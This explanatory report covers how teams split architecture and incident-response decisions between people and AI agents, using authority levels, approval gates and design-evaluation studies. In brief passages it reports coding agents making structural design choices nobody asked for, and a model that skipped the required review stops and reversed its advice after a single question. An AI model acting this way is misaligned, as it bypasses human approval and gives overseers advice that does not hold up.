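# Dividing decisions between humans and AI in system architecture and production incident diagnosis

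## What there is to decide, and what it means to divide it

Software that many people use at once, such as an online shop or a bank's payment system, calls for two kinds of engineering judgement. The first is software architecture, in which engineers choose, before and during construction, which parts the system has, how those parts exchange data and what each may depend on. The second is incident response, in which engineers watch the system in production (the live version that serves real users), find out why it fails and restore it.

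Language models now take part in both system architecture and incident diagnosis. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and using tools over many steps, for instance to read files, run tests or query logs. Coding agents such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor can propose and carry out changes to a system's structure. Other agents investigate outages and, in a few cases, have permission to repair what they find. A team that uses agents has to choose which decisions to hand over to them, and that choice depends on what a decision involves in each kind of work.

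### Architecture decisions

An architecture decision is a choice about a system's structure that is hard to change later. For example, an online shop whose payment code is part of the same program as everything else might consider moving payments into a service, a separate program that the checkout calls over the network. The payment developers could then release new versions without waiting for the rest of the shop, but every purchase would depend on a network call, which takes time and can fail. Reversing the move two years later could take months, because other teams would have written code that depends on the new service.

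Engineers discuss such choices in terms of quality attributes, the properties other than function by which they judge a design. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as readiness for correct service, reliability as continuity of correct service, and maintainability as the ability to undergo modifications and repairs. Another common attribute is latency, the time a user waits for a response. Splitting off payments improves maintainability but worsens latency. A choice that improves one attribute at the expense of another is a trade-off, and engineers can't settle it by calculation until somebody has said how much extra waiting a faster release is worth.

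Teams easily lose the reasons for such choices. In Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), Michael Nygard described a newcomer who doesn't know the reasons for an old decision and can only accept or change it blindly. Accepting too many decisions this way leaves a team afraid to change anything, while changing one may remove something that protected a requirement nobody has tested yet. Nygard proposed the architecture decision record (ADR), a text file of one or two pages kept with the code, in which the team describes a single decision, the competing forces behind it, and all its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's software website, adds that the team should list the serious alternatives with their pros and cons, how confident it was, and what changes in circumstances should make it reconsider. In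 its record, the shop might write that it will operate payments as a separate service, that releases will get faster, and that checkout will get slower and need a plan for when the payments service does not respond.

### Incidents and their stages

Suppose the shop makes the split, and this turns out to be a poor plan. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI methods for running online services, gives an example of the trouble that follows. A new release of the payment service keeps objects in a cache, a store of recently used data, that has no size limit, so memory fills up. The program stalls while it tries to reclaim memory, payment calls slow down, and the checkout resends them when it gets no response. The repeated calls add traffic and slow everything further, until the service misses its service-level objective (SLO), the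 performance target its operators have set.

Each link in this chain has a standard name. A fault is a condition that can produce incorrect behaviour, here the unlimited cache. An error is the incorrect internal state that a fault produces, here the excessive memory use. A failure occurs when the delivered service deviates from its specification, as it does here when customers cannot pay in reasonable time. A symptom is an observable sign of an error, such as the alert on an engineer's phone. The impact here is the abandoned orders. An incident is a period in which a service violates its operating objective or is at credible risk of doing so.

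Avižienis and colleagues qualify these terms in two ways. A fault can lie dormant without producing an error, and many errors never reach the user. A service can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification described the wrong thing. Logs alone will rarely reveal such a failure, so somebody has to know what the service was for.

Root cause is the vaguest of these terms. Zhao and colleagues define it as the first condition, in the chain of causes the investigators traced, that an operator could have done something about, and they allow that an incident may have several. The root cause therefore depends on how far the investigation went and what the operators had the power to change. The configuration of the faulty release qualifies, but an architect might go further back, to the checkout's unrestrained retries, or further still, to the decision to put a network between checkout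 and payments. Whoever names a root cause has to judge where to stop looking, and a team can delegate that judgement or keep it.

The survey divides the handling of an incident into six stages, each with its own output:

- **Detect.** Establish that payment latency is abnormal, since when, and how badly.
- **Triage.** Group the related alerts into one incident (the checkout will be raising alerts of its own), give it a class and a severity, and route it to an owner.
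- **Localize.** Rank the services, changes or pieces of code most likely to contain the cause. Retries make this hard, since they can make the checkout look sicker than the payment service that is slowing it down.
- **Diagnose.** Explain the mechanism, from cache to memory to stalls to retries, with the evidence for each step and the remaining uncertainty.
- **Mitigate.** Restore the service, whether or not the action removes the cause. Restarting the program lowers latency for a while and leaves the fault in place. Rolling back to the previous release removes it, though recovery is complete only when the SLO and the queues of waiting work are back to an acceptable state.
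- **Learn.** Turn the verified outcome into a new test, a new monitor or a better runbook, the written procedure that operators follow.

An AI system that is good at one stage of incident response is not necessarily good at the next. Researchers judge detection by its delay and false alarms, localization by whether the true cause is among the top few candidates, and mitigation by recovery and side effects. Claiming that an AI system "handles incidents" therefore means little without naming the stage.

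### Four parts of one decision

Each stage or design choice also involves four jobs to assign: proposing options, deciding on one, executing it, and answering for the result. One engineer has often done all four, which is why people don't distinguish them in ordinary speech.

In the payment incident, these roles can belong to four different parties. An agent that has read the logs proposes rolling back the release. The engineer on call decides to do it. The deployment system executes the rollback by replacing the running program. When the shop's bank asks for an explanation, the manager responsible for payments answers for the outage and the choice of remedy.

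A change in company policy would change who decides the second part and leave the others as they were. Suppose the operations team wrote a rule in spring that permits automatic rollback of any release less than an hour old. The team has then decided months in advance for a whole class of cases, and the agent settles only whether tonight's case belongs to that class. Humans still made the decision, but none of them looked at this incident.

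Architecture decision records (ADRs) use a status to separate proposing from deciding. A record is "proposed" while discussion continues and "accepted" once the team agrees, so an agent can draft any number of records without deciding anything. In practice, it can be hard to tell where proposing ends and deciding begins. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a group discussion in which one practitioner described how Claude had confirmed that a component should become a separate service and, after "a few back and forth", had made the split. The decision was made somewhere in that short exchange. The group nonetheless agreed that AI may generate and weigh options while a human architect makes the final decision and answers for it.

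Dividing decisions also requires settling how much counts as one decision. A coding agent may edit, test and retry hundreds of times in an afternoon, and no overseer could rule on every edit. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the place of human judgement in autonomous AI systems, treats each complete cycle of editing, testing and retrying in a sandbox (an isolated environment) as a single unit. This keeps the overseer's workload manageable, but a person sees the choices the agent made within a cycle only as part of the finished result, if at all.

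### Stages and degrees of automation

Engineers in other fields had to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed. The standard reference, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems. It separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each can be automated to a different degree, on a scale of ten levels. For example, an incident tool might gather every relevant log unaided, analyse the logs with some human steering, and leave both the choice and the action to a person.

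The four functions map loosely onto three of the four parts of a decision. Acquisition and analysis contribute to the proposal, selection is deciding, and implementation is executing. The fourth part, answering for the result, has no counterpart because the model doesn't cover what happens after the action.

Its main test for any division of work is the effect on the people who remain, because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. The effects it considers are mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action come second. An engineer who reads an agent's summary of the logs may still make the decision, but on different evidence from an engineer who reads the logs themselves.

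Later researchers have criticised models of this kind. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude from twenty years of realistic simulator studies that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance when people control complex industrial processes. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues that the 2000 model tells a designer what the machine should do but not what person and machine should achieve together. It also cites Ben Shneiderman's 2020 framework, which rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. There is also evidence that dividing the work does not guarantee better results. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, found that people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone.

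These are good reasons not to use a level of automation to predict results. They are weaker objections to using the model to record who is allowed to do what, which is how research on incident agents uses it.

### Five levels of authority

Zhao and colleagues follow this tradition in separating what a system can do from what it may do. They define a system's authority level by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision, and they put the condition in formal terms. At each step $t$ of an investigation the agent picks a move $d_t$, which may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation to a person, or a stop. If the move is an action $a_t$ on the running service, it has to come from a permitted set:

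$$d_t = a_t \;\Rightarrow\; a_t \in A_t^{\text{allowed}}$$

Here $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$ contains the actions the agent may take without asking anyone. More evidence can make the agent more certain of its diagnosis, but only a change of policy or permission can enlarge this set.

The table gives the five levels. Its second and third columns follow Zhao and colleagues, who created the scale only for running services. This report adds the last column to extend the scale to design work.

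| Level | What the system may do in operations | What people must do | Counterpart in design work |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Interpret the output and act | Rank modules by how heavily others depend on them |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain, recommend | Select the evidence, choose and execute | Draft options, or an ADR with the status "proposed" |
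| L2, read-only investigator | Choose its own queries, over many steps | Approve conclusions and make or approve every change | Explore the code and its history unaided and report on the structure |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare a bounded action, or execute it after explicit approval | Authorise each such step | Carry out a restructuring that an architect has accepted |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and execute reversible actions that people approved in advance | Define the policy and review exceptions | Reorganise code within written rules, where the team can undo the change |

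Each step up the scale requires stronger safeguards. An L2 system needs a budget, an audit trail and a rule for when to stop. An L3 system needs a preview of changes, a way to undo them, and an approval gate where the agent halts until a person permits the next step. An L4 system needs limits on the range of actions, trials on a small share of traffic before a full change, checks that the service recovered, and a switch that turns the agent off.

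A high level does not mean that a system is sophisticated. A controller that can only restart a stalled program, under a rule written in advance, is at L4. An agent that reconstructs an intricate failure from gigabytes of logs is at L2 if it is not allowed to change anything. Most of the 22 language-model systems in the survey's audit are at L2 or lower.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead defines its levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is the operator and does most of the planning and deciding, while the agent helps on request. The paper points out that an agent at this level must recognise matters of preference in order to leave them to the user, a difficulty that a scale of permissions hides. This difficulty arises constantly in architecture, where a trade-off between release speed and latency, for example, is a matter of preference but can easily be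 mistaken for a technical detail.

The scale fits design work least well at L4, its highest level. L4 covers reversible actions, and an architecture decision is by definition hard to reverse. Taken strictly, L4 in design therefore covers tidying and small reorganisations but hardly any architecture decisions. An agent that decides where one service ends and another begins, without a person accepting the choice, has gone beyond L4. Version control makes it easy to overlook how hard such decisions are to reverse. A developer can restore yesterday's code with one command, but that command does not restore customer records already converted to a new format, or change code that other teams have since written to work with the new arrangement.

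### Criticality as the rule for oversight

A team that has a scale of authority still has to choose which level to grant. Van Heesch and colleagues report a discussion that produced a rule of thumb based on criticality, their term for the combination of uncertainty and cost of change. An agent may have more freedom and people may check less when criticality is low, but people keep control and make sure they fully understand the choice when it is high. One participant proposed the definition and nobody dissented.

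In the shop, an agent can choose between two logging libraries because a developer can swap one for the other in an afternoon, though it may be quite unclear which is better. The format for payment records gets harder to change over time, since every month of trading adds records that would have to be converted. A brief review may be enough if the team has used the format for a decade in other products, because the uncertainty is then small. But if an agent has just suggested the format and nobody on the team knows it, the choice is both uncertain and hard to reverse.

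The support for the rule is fairly thin. It consists of expert opinion from one 90-minute session with 22 people at a software patterns conference in July 2026. Of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 held academic posts, and the median experience in architecture was five years. The session did not test whether teams that set oversight by criticality have better systems or fewer outages. The rule is sensible and close to how engineers already treat risk, which probably explains the lack of dissent.

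The rule also has a gap, because cost of change covers what it takes to correct a decision but not the harm done before anyone corrects it. Rolling back a release is easy to undo, but if the older version cannot read records that the newer one wrote, ten minutes may be enough to damage thousands of orders. The participants seem to have sensed this. One would accept things he did not fully understand as long as he could estimate that the "blast radius", the extent of possible damage, was bounded. Another grew more frightened the closer a change came to production and its ten million users. For incident work, at least, the rule needs to include this harm as a third quantity.

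The reason is how long each kind of mistake takes to show. A wrong design can look right for years. The payment split causes no trouble until traffic doubles, or until a release ships with a bad cache and checkout retries without limit. By then the people who chose it may have left, dozens of later decisions depend on it, and nobody can say with confidence how the alternative would have turned out. This is why *Architecture Decision Record* advises writing for people who will want to understand the system months or years later.

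A wrong mitigation often shows within minutes, because the SLO fails to recover. But the engineer may have to act before the decisive evidence arrives, and each action changes the system and so the evidence for the next one. Slow human review also does more harm in incidents than in design. An architect can usually think about an ADR for a week without much harm, but an engineer who takes twenty minutes to approve a correct rollback adds twenty minutes to the outage. The pressure to let an agent act alone is therefore strongest in incidents, where people can at least detect a mistake quickly. In design, people have ample time to review but get very little feedback on whether they reviewed well.

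## Choosing between design trade-offs

Whether the online shop should split off its payment code depends on how much its owners value faster releases compared with a quick, dependable checkout. Architects have methods for breaking a large judgement like this into steps. These methods help divide the work between people and AI because a model can do much more of some steps than of others.

### From business goals to a choice

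Attribute-Driven Design (ADD) is a method for creating an architecture. The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which Kazman, Klein and Clements described in 2000, is a method for evaluating one.

*An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2025) lists seven steps in ADD. In step 1, the architect reviews the drivers, the requirements that shape the structure. These are the main functions, the quality attributes, the fixed constraints and general concerns such as how to log errors. The architect then repeats the other six steps in rounds. In each round, they pick a few drivers as the goal (step 2), pick the part of the system to refine (3), select design concepts such as patterns or ready-made frameworks (4), turn them into components with responsibilities and interfaces (5), sketch the result and record the decisions (6),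 and check whether the round met its goal (7). An ATAM team writes stakeholders' quality needs as testable scenarios, ranks them, and examines how the design decisions help or hurt each one.

The shop can use the two together, starting with business goals, which have to come from its managers. They want to offer new payment methods as they enter new countries, and they don't want to lose orders on busy days. A model can summarise interviews with them, point out contradictions and ask about gaps. Cervantes and colleagues began their own experiments this way, telling the model to check the requirements for consistency and ask questions.

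The team then turns each goal into a quality scenario, which names an event, the response the system should give, and a measure of that response. "Payments should be easy to change" is too vague for comparing designs, so the team might specify that the payment team can add a card provider and release the change within a day, without any other team having to release anything. A second scenario, for operating effort, might require that two engineers can keep the whole system running, nights included. A third, for consistency, might require that the shop never takes money for an order it has not recorded, even if a server fails in the middle of a purchase. A model can draft dozens of these scenarios in minutes and may well include one that the team missed. But choosing the numbers commits the shop to spending money, and the model can't determine whether the release has to take a day or could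 take a week.

Next, the team rates each scenario's importance to the business and its technical difficulty. A model can estimate the difficulty, and an architect can correct the estimate. But the model can only guess at the importance unless somebody states it.

Steps 4 and 5 of ADD produce candidate designs. Cervantes and colleagues consider these steps particularly difficult because architects must choose from so many patterns, frameworks and cloud products, and they expect models to be most valuable here. The shop might compare a single system, which the teams release as one program, with microservices, which are small programs that the teams release separately and that call one another over the network.

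The team examines each candidate for risks, sensitivity points and trade-offs. Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2026) define these ATAM terms in *Towards Supporting Quality Architecture Evaluation with LLM Tools*. A risk is a problematic decision that may have bad consequences if nobody deals with it. A sensitivity point is a decision that affects whether the system achieves a particular scenario, such as how often the checkout resends an unanswered payment call. A trade-off is a decision that affects several scenarios, such as putting a network call between checkout and payments, which makes payments easier to change but consistency harder to guarantee. Models are good at listing these points, but somebody still has to work out which ones matter.

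Choosing between the candidate designs is the last step. By then the team knows roughly what it would gain and lose with each one, and has to decide which losses the organization will accept.

### A worked example with weights

A weighted score makes this last step visible. Suppose the shop scores both candidates from 0 to 10. Higher is always better, so a 9 for operating effort means the system takes little effort to run. All the numbers here are invented.

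| Quality attribute | Single system | Microservices | Weight in a company with many teams | Weight in a company with few engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change independence | 4 | 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Operating effort | 9 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Consistency | 9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The total for a design is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its attribute. In the company with many teams, which keep blocking one another's releases, microservices win:

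$$\text{single: } 0.7 \cdot 4 + 0.2 \cdot 9 + 0.1 \cdot 9 = 5.5 \qquad \text{micro: } 0.7 \cdot 9 + 0.2 \cdot 4 + 0.1 \cdot 5 = 7.6$$

In the company with few engineers, the single system wins:

$$\text{single: } 0.2 \cdot 4 + 0.5 \cdot 9 + 0.3 \cdot 9 = 8.0 \qquad \text{micro: } 0.2 \cdot 9 + 0.5 \cdot 4 + 0.3 \cdot 5 = 5.3$$

The designs and their scores are the same in both calculations, so the weights alone settle the choice. It is also possible to work out where the answer flips. Microservices lead by 5 points on change independence and trail by 5 on operating effort and 4 on consistency. Since the weights add up to 1, microservices win exactly when

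$$w_{\text{change}} > \frac{4 + w_{\text{effort}}}{9}$$

Microservices therefore always win if change independence carries more than half the weight, and always lose if it carries less than four ninths. An adviser who doesn't know how much weight the shop gives change independence could describe both designs perfectly and still have no basis for recommending one. Errors in the scores matter less in this example. With the first set of weights, microservices' score for change independence would have to drop from 9 to 6 before the two designs tied.

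In a weighted sum, high scores on some criteria can offset a failure on another, so if the shop must never charge for an unrecorded order, it should rule out designs that allow this before it scores anything. Some scores also depend on who will run the system. Microservices might deserve a 4 for operating effort in a shop with two operations engineers and a 7 in one that already runs fifty services. The calculation therefore needs facts about the organisation to set the scores, as well as its preferences to set the weights.

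### What models have managed in tests

Researchers have mostly tested the steps that come before the choice, and usually on a small scale. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) cites a systematic review that found the same in research on language models in architecture.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, tested whether models can supply the reasons for a decision. They collected 100 architecture problems from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and from discussions on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each came with the solution that people had settled on and the reasons they had given for it. Five models received the problem and the solution and had to write the reasons, which the researchers compared with the human ones:

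$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{reasons given by both}}{\text{all reasons from the model}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{reasons given by both}}{\text{all reasons from the humans}}$$

The models worked in three set-ups: a plain request, a request to go through advantages and disadvantages step by step, and a group of five cooperating agents with different roles. The table gives averages over the five models.

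| Set-up | Precision | Recall | Reasons per problem | Misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.278 | 0.627 | 4.6 | 3.2% |
| Step by step | 0.237 | 0.684 | 5.8 | 2.3% |
| Five agents | 0.267 | 0.715 | 5.3 | 1.6% |

The models' reasons were better than their precision suggests. Judging by the figures, the humans gave only about two reasons per problem, so even if the five-agent set-up had found every one of them, its precision would have been only 0.37. The researchers judged another 64 to 69 per cent of the models' reasons to be correct and helpful, although the humans had not mentioned them. However, the models did not keep to the few reasons that had mattered to the people involved.

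Zhou and colleagues also found that only 16 per cent of the answers to a plain request discussed any weakness of the decision. In one case GPT-3.5 wrote that running parts of a program as separate processes would use resources more efficiently, but didn't mention the overhead of passing data between them. The answer to the step-by-step request did mention it. Since the models only had to justify decisions that people had already made, the study can't show how well they choose. It does suggest that teams should explicitly ask for disadvantages when they have an agent write up the reasons for an ADR.

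Capilla and colleagues studied the choice more directly. In a university course, nine teams of six students spent four weeks applying ATAM to an order and delivery system that was moving from a single program to microservices. The researchers gave the teams' reports to Microsoft Copilot and prompted it at each step of the analysis. They excluded two teams whose scenarios were poor. Two of the researchers, both experienced architects, then wrote a reference answer, which a third checked.

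Copilot listed more trade-offs than the students did for six of the seven remaining teams. The researchers write that it did so in all cases, but their table shows a tie at four each for one team. Some of Copilot's trade-offs concerned cost and usability, which the students had been told to ignore. It also found risks in almost every scenario, whether or not the risks were critical, and the researchers disregarded several. Their own reference answer named one risk for security, one for performance, and none for reliability or availability. For one team, the researchers rated the risk of a slowdown from encryption at 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, while Copilot rated it at 3.

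Copilot's selection of scenarios differed from the students' in only 4 of 30 cases, but agreement with novices is weak evidence of good judgement. The study also could not easily have shown Copilot choosing better than an expert, because the researchers used their own judgement as the answer key. In the abstract, they claim "better and more accurate results" in most cases. They are more cautious in the discussion, where they conclude that models outperform humans (in this study, students) at generating candidate risks, "but not necessarily in the evaluation activity".

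In the study, a team had picked a weaker form of encryption because it was a bit faster. The researchers preferred the stronger one but conceded that such decisions depend heavily on the customer's needs. They point out that nobody can assess whether security should get more weight than performance without information about the customer.

In 2025 experiments, Cervantes and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description of ADD and a prioritised list of drivers, and had it produce whole designs. They mostly confirmed its decisions, to see how good the result would be without much correction. Two of the researchers, Cervantes and Kazman, wrote the textbook on ADD, so they were testing their own method. The first design, for a hotel pricing system, was fairly similar to a solution in that textbook, with microservices and separate handling of reading and writing data. The researchers remark that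 these are very common decisions today. When they repeated the task three times without ADD, the model proposed microservices each time. That wasn't necessarily wrong, since the textbook solution used them too, but it's unclear whether the model compared them with a simpler structure or just produced the usual pattern.

For the second system, which sells event tickets, two architects from one company reviewed the design against eight drivers in a 90-minute meeting. One judged that it satisfied two drivers, partly satisfied five and failed one. The other judged that it satisfied three, partly satisfied four and failed one. Both rejected the plan for recovering from a major failure, in which a component inside a single service would switch operations to a backup region. They thought recovery had to be handled at the level of the whole system.

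The model also changed its recommendations easily when questioned. It proposed a service mesh, an extra layer that manages traffic between services, but switched to a simpler gateway when the researchers questioned the complexity. The gateway may well have been the better choice, but if one question was enough to reverse the recommendation, it can't have rested on much comparison of the options. The model also frequently failed to stop for review after each step, although its instructions required it, so a prompt instruction alone is not a reliable approval gate.

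In the later journal version, *Better Together* by Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2026), four professional architects evaluated a design. The paper reports that the generated architectures satisfy their drivers, whereas the 2025 version reported that they did so partially. The researchers still argue for human guidance, especially on the most critical and nuanced decisions.

The same three researchers compared the decisions of models and human architects in *LLMs as Assistants in Software Architecture Design* (Cervantes, Cai and Kazman, 2026). The models suggested relevant options for several design problems, but the architects often disagreed with or distrusted these suggestions because the models frequently lacked context and were inconsistent. The inconsistency is more informative than the disagreement, which doesn't show who was right. A model that gives different answers to the same question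 isn't applying stable weights to the competing goals, whoever chose those weights.

Several of the models in these tests are now old. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a GPT-4 version from June 2023, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, partly because they needed problems that had appeared after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also several generations behind. Capilla and colleagues don't state which model Copilot was running, and they leave models built for longer reasoning to future work. Newer models probably make fewer outright mistakes, such as forgetting an instruction or overlooking a cost. But they still lack information about the shop's priorities until somebody supplies it. Research has also concentrated on single agents with a single task, as *Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (2026) points out, so there is less evidence about groups of agents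 that design, evaluate and revise together.

### Can a team write the weights down?

An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly offers an explanation for this pattern, based on a distinction between "how" and "should" questions. A "how" question, like how to make two services tolerate each other's failures, has answers in the documentation and open-source code that models are trained on. A "should" question, like whether to have two services at all, depends on facts that no training data contains, such as the operations team having only three people, the finance chief having just frozen cloud spending, or the last reorganisation having demoralised the payments team. Because "the weights live in your organization, not on the internet", a model can list the trade-offs but cannot weigh them.

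The essay also argues that models have been trained on millions of decisions but almost none of the consequences, because years may pass between a badly drawn boundary and the outage it causes, and hardly anyone records the connection. It adds that faster coding makes bad decisions more dangerous. A questionable design used to take months to build, which gave somebody time to notice, but a team can now build a fleet of services in a week and then live with the decision for years.

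The authors have an interest in the conclusion because they sell a six-week course in making architectural decisions, which they recommend at the end. They also support their case with experience rather than data. That doesn't make them wrong, but their claim that a model "cannot" weigh trade-offs is worth testing against the obvious reply that people can write the weights down and give them to the model.

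The reply works well for facts. Each of the essay's three examples fits in a sentence, though few managers would put the third in a file the whole company can read. With these facts, a model could correct its scores and might well advise a team of three against running microservices.

Preferences are harder to write down. The priorities that Cervantes and colleagues supplied for the hotel system listed performance, reliability, availability and scalability as high in both importance and difficulty. A model can use these ratings to decide what to work on first, but not which attribute to sacrifice when two of them conflict. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, an older technique that Capilla and colleagues mention, deals with this by having people compare attributes two at a time. This takes longer, and people may find that they have no settled answer. A manager might give consistency a low weight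 until an architect explains that this means charging some customers for lost orders. In such cases people form the weights partly through the discussion, so they couldn't have written them down beforehand.

The model also has to apply the written priorities throughout the design process. In the ticketing experiment, the requirements included a system for managing venues, and the model largely ignored it. That may be a weakness of an older model working with long documents. Cervantes and colleagues did not ask the model to analyse trade-offs explicitly, and they left evaluating its ability to do so to future work. A simple test would be to change the weights on the priorities, keep everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation changes when it should.

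The essay is right about the default case, in which a developer asks a model for an architecture and mentions no priorities. Its claim is too strong for a team that has stated them. Its argument about consequences also applies to people, since architects change jobs before their designs fail too. But a team that writes down weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has already made most of the decision. The model only has to score the candidates and do the arithmetic, much as the agent with the rollback rule only had to recognise that the rule covered tonight's release.

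At least one company already works along these lines. A participant in van Heesch and colleagues' session described a document of architectural rules that both developers and AI must follow and only humans may edit. The document has to be short and precise, and it covers strategic choices such as which technologies the company uses.

### What practitioners want to keep

The participants in that session wanted people to write the rules for agents and make the final decision, largely because models lack context about the team's skills and the company's strategy and constraints. One participant called the system's division into components "highly strategic" because it shapes how the system can evolve.

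Participants agreed less about how much of the preparatory work to hand over. Some deliberately avoid AI for certain tasks because they fear losing the skill or because they enjoy the work. Others saw no point in doing something that the tool can do. One worried that an architect who accepts a working solution from AI never sees the other possible solutions. Such an architect has still delivered a proper design but, in the participant's words, is "just not brilliant anymore". This is at odds with Cervantes, Cai and Kazman, who found models useful as a source of design options and as a creative catalyst. Both could be true, since a model asked for one design will usually return one, but it can return five if the architect asks for five.

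The consensus deserves some caution. The session was open to anyone at the conference and ran as a moderated discussion in one large circle, rather than as a focus group of the usual 6 to 12 people. The researchers noted that 19 of the 22 participants contributed actively, but the transcript doesn't identify speakers, so the number who held each view is unknown. The researchers summarised the discussion by theme without a formal coding procedure, and five participants confirmed the findings. Six of those who returned the questionnaire rated themselves novices with AI tools. People who attend a conference on design patterns also tend to care more about architecture than most developers do.

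Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger group for *To Copilot and Beyond*. In July 2025 they sent the survey to 8,000 Microsoft developers and received 860 valid responses. Of the respondents, 223 wrote substantive answers about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in design and planning and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted these answers into themes that two researchers had reviewed, and a theme counted for an answer if at least two models assigned it. An answer could belong to several themes.

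The developers most often wanted a tool that turns an accepted design into tasks and a schedule (30.5 per cent). They also wanted a partner for exploring alternative architectures (27.8 per cent), a reviewer that looks for risks and trade-offs in a proposed design (20.6 per cent), a way to recover the reasons behind old decisions (19.7 per cent) and help with design documents (15.2 per cent). They wanted the exploring partner to offer substantially different designs, ask questions when it lacks information, and record why the team discarded an option. They wanted the reviewer to cite evidence for each criticism. They did not want any of the tools to make the final design decision. These requests correspond to L1 on the scale of authority levels, or L2 where the tool gathers its own information.

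These preferences are weak evidence of what AI can do. Choudhuri and colleagues go further and argue that the boundary came from professional identity, accountability and ownership, and did not reflect capability at all. The developers drew it even around tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle. The researchers conclude that better models alone are unlikely to move it.

The survey's quotations make this less certain. One developer didn't trust AI to design anything because "it hallucinates". Another expected it to fall back on the same known pattern whatever the design, and a third complained of a bias towards old solutions. These complaints are about capability, so better models could resolve them. The survey also records what developers at one company said they wanted in mid-2025, which may differ from what they do when a deadline is close and the suggested design looks fine.

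Neither the survey nor the focus group measured whether people choose better than models. Even if people choose no better, a team may have reasons to make a decision itself, for example because it needs to understand the system it runs or because somebody has to explain the choice to the bank. The team also has to notice that there is a decision to make. The service mesh would have gone into the ticketing system as one more entry in a long document if the researchers had not questioned it, and coding agents settle many such design questions without being asked.

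## Design decisions that coding agents make unasked

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks a coding agent to let customers pay with gift cards. The request doesn't mention structure, so the agent picks a data store for the balances and decides whether to extend the checkout, extend the payment service or create a new service. It may also add a framework, a ready-made skeleton that developers fill with their own code. The developer tries the feature, sees the balance go down and accepts the change. By the time somebody asks, months later, where gift-card balances should be stored, three other teams' programs already read them from the place the agent picked.

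When a coding agent makes a design decision unasked, it proposes, decides and executes, and the developer approves the code without noticing that it contains a choice. Konrad, Adam and colleagues call this "vibe architecting" in *Architecture Without Architects* (2026), after "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it in plain language. They note that an agent can choose a framework, a database, a login system and a deployment method in one interaction, within seconds, and leave no record of its reasons. A team might have discussed these choices for days. One participant in the session that van Heesch and colleagues ran had learned to write a detailed plan first, because an agent given a one-line request "assumes things that I thought a different way".

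### Where the unasked choices come from

Konrad and colleagues surveyed six coding tools and identified five mechanisms that shape a program's design. One is model selection. Different models structure code differently, so a developer who picks another model from a menu may also change the design. Another is task decomposition. Claude Code can split a job among sub-agents that each work on particular files, and the way it splits the job shapes how the program is divided into modules.

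Default configuration matters when developers have written no rules for the agent, which then falls back on whatever was common in its training data. Scaffolding starts a project from a template whose author has already chosen the framework, database, login system and deployment. An agent that generates a whole project from one prompt makes all those choices itself. The last mechanism is the integration protocol, which determines how the new system connects to others. Tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models access to outside software, produce systems that also use it. Older tools write each connection directly into the code, which ties the system to the platform that generated it.

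The survey shows that these mechanisms exist, but not how often each one determines an important design decision. The model's developer, the template's author and the tool's vendor each decide part of the design, so not every choice is the agent's own. Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, which generate web applications, all default to React, TypeScript and Tailwind. Developers can therefore move easily between projects, but a security flaw in one of these technologies would affect many systems.

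### How a prompt brings in new parts

The wording of a prompt matters even more when the system being built contains a language model itself, such as a chatbot for the shop's customers. The instructions the program sends to its model then determine which other parts the program needs. Konrad and colleagues call this prompt-architecture coupling and describe six forms.

| What the prompt asks for | Parts the program then needs | Type |
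|---|---|---|
| Answers in a fixed format | Parser, validator, retry handler, fallback answer | Contingent |
| Examples selected for each query | Model and database for finding similar texts, process for maintaining the examples | Contingent |
| Use of named tools | Router, validator, error handler, loop that repeats calls | Fundamental |
| Reasoning steps between tool calls | Record of the current state, validator, timeout handler | Fundamental |
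| Answers based on retrieved documents | Pipeline that splits, indexes and ranks documents | Contingent |
| Input within a size limit | Summariser, filter, extractor | Contingent |

A contingent coupling may weaken as models improve. For example, a model that always returns valid output needs less checking. A fundamental coupling remains however good the model gets, because some program still has to carry out the tool calls. The researchers derived the six from the documentation of model providers and two popular programming libraries, and say nobody has validated them empirically.

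In one illustration, Claude Code built a customer-service chatbot from each of three prompts, with default settings and the same model inside each finished chatbot. The first prompt asked for a bot that answers product questions from a list of frequently asked questions, and the result had 141 lines of code in 2 files. The second asked for answers in a fixed format with validation, and the result had 472 lines in 4 files. The third named three tools, for searching a knowledge base, looking up an account and escalating to a human, and the result had 827 lines in 6 files.

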